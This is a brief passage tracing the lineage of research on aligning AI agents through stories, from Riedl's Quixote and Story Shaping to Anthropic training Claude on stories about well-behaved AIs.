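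Riedl's collaborators continued this line of work. Frazier and colleagues cite Quixote, along with the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences. *Story Shaping* (2023), another project involving Riedl, cites both Quixote's line of work and the comic-strip study. It rewards an agent for making its surroundings resemble the world of an example story, and reports that people could see the difference in the agent's behaviour. It is less certain whether Quixote influenced Jiminy Cricket or MACHIAVELLI.

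Training Claude on stories parallels the work on Scheherazade and Quixote, but Kutasov and colleagues do not mention Riedl, Harrison or either system. They explain their method through Anthropic's earlier work on training models with invented documents. People interested in alignment had certainly heard of Quixote, since it was discussed on LessWrong, one of their main forums. One commenter there suggested in effect that an AI should start with simple stories of good and evil and move on to morally complicated ones later, as children do. Anthropic trained Claude on stories about well-behaved AIs after it had already been trained on the science fiction.
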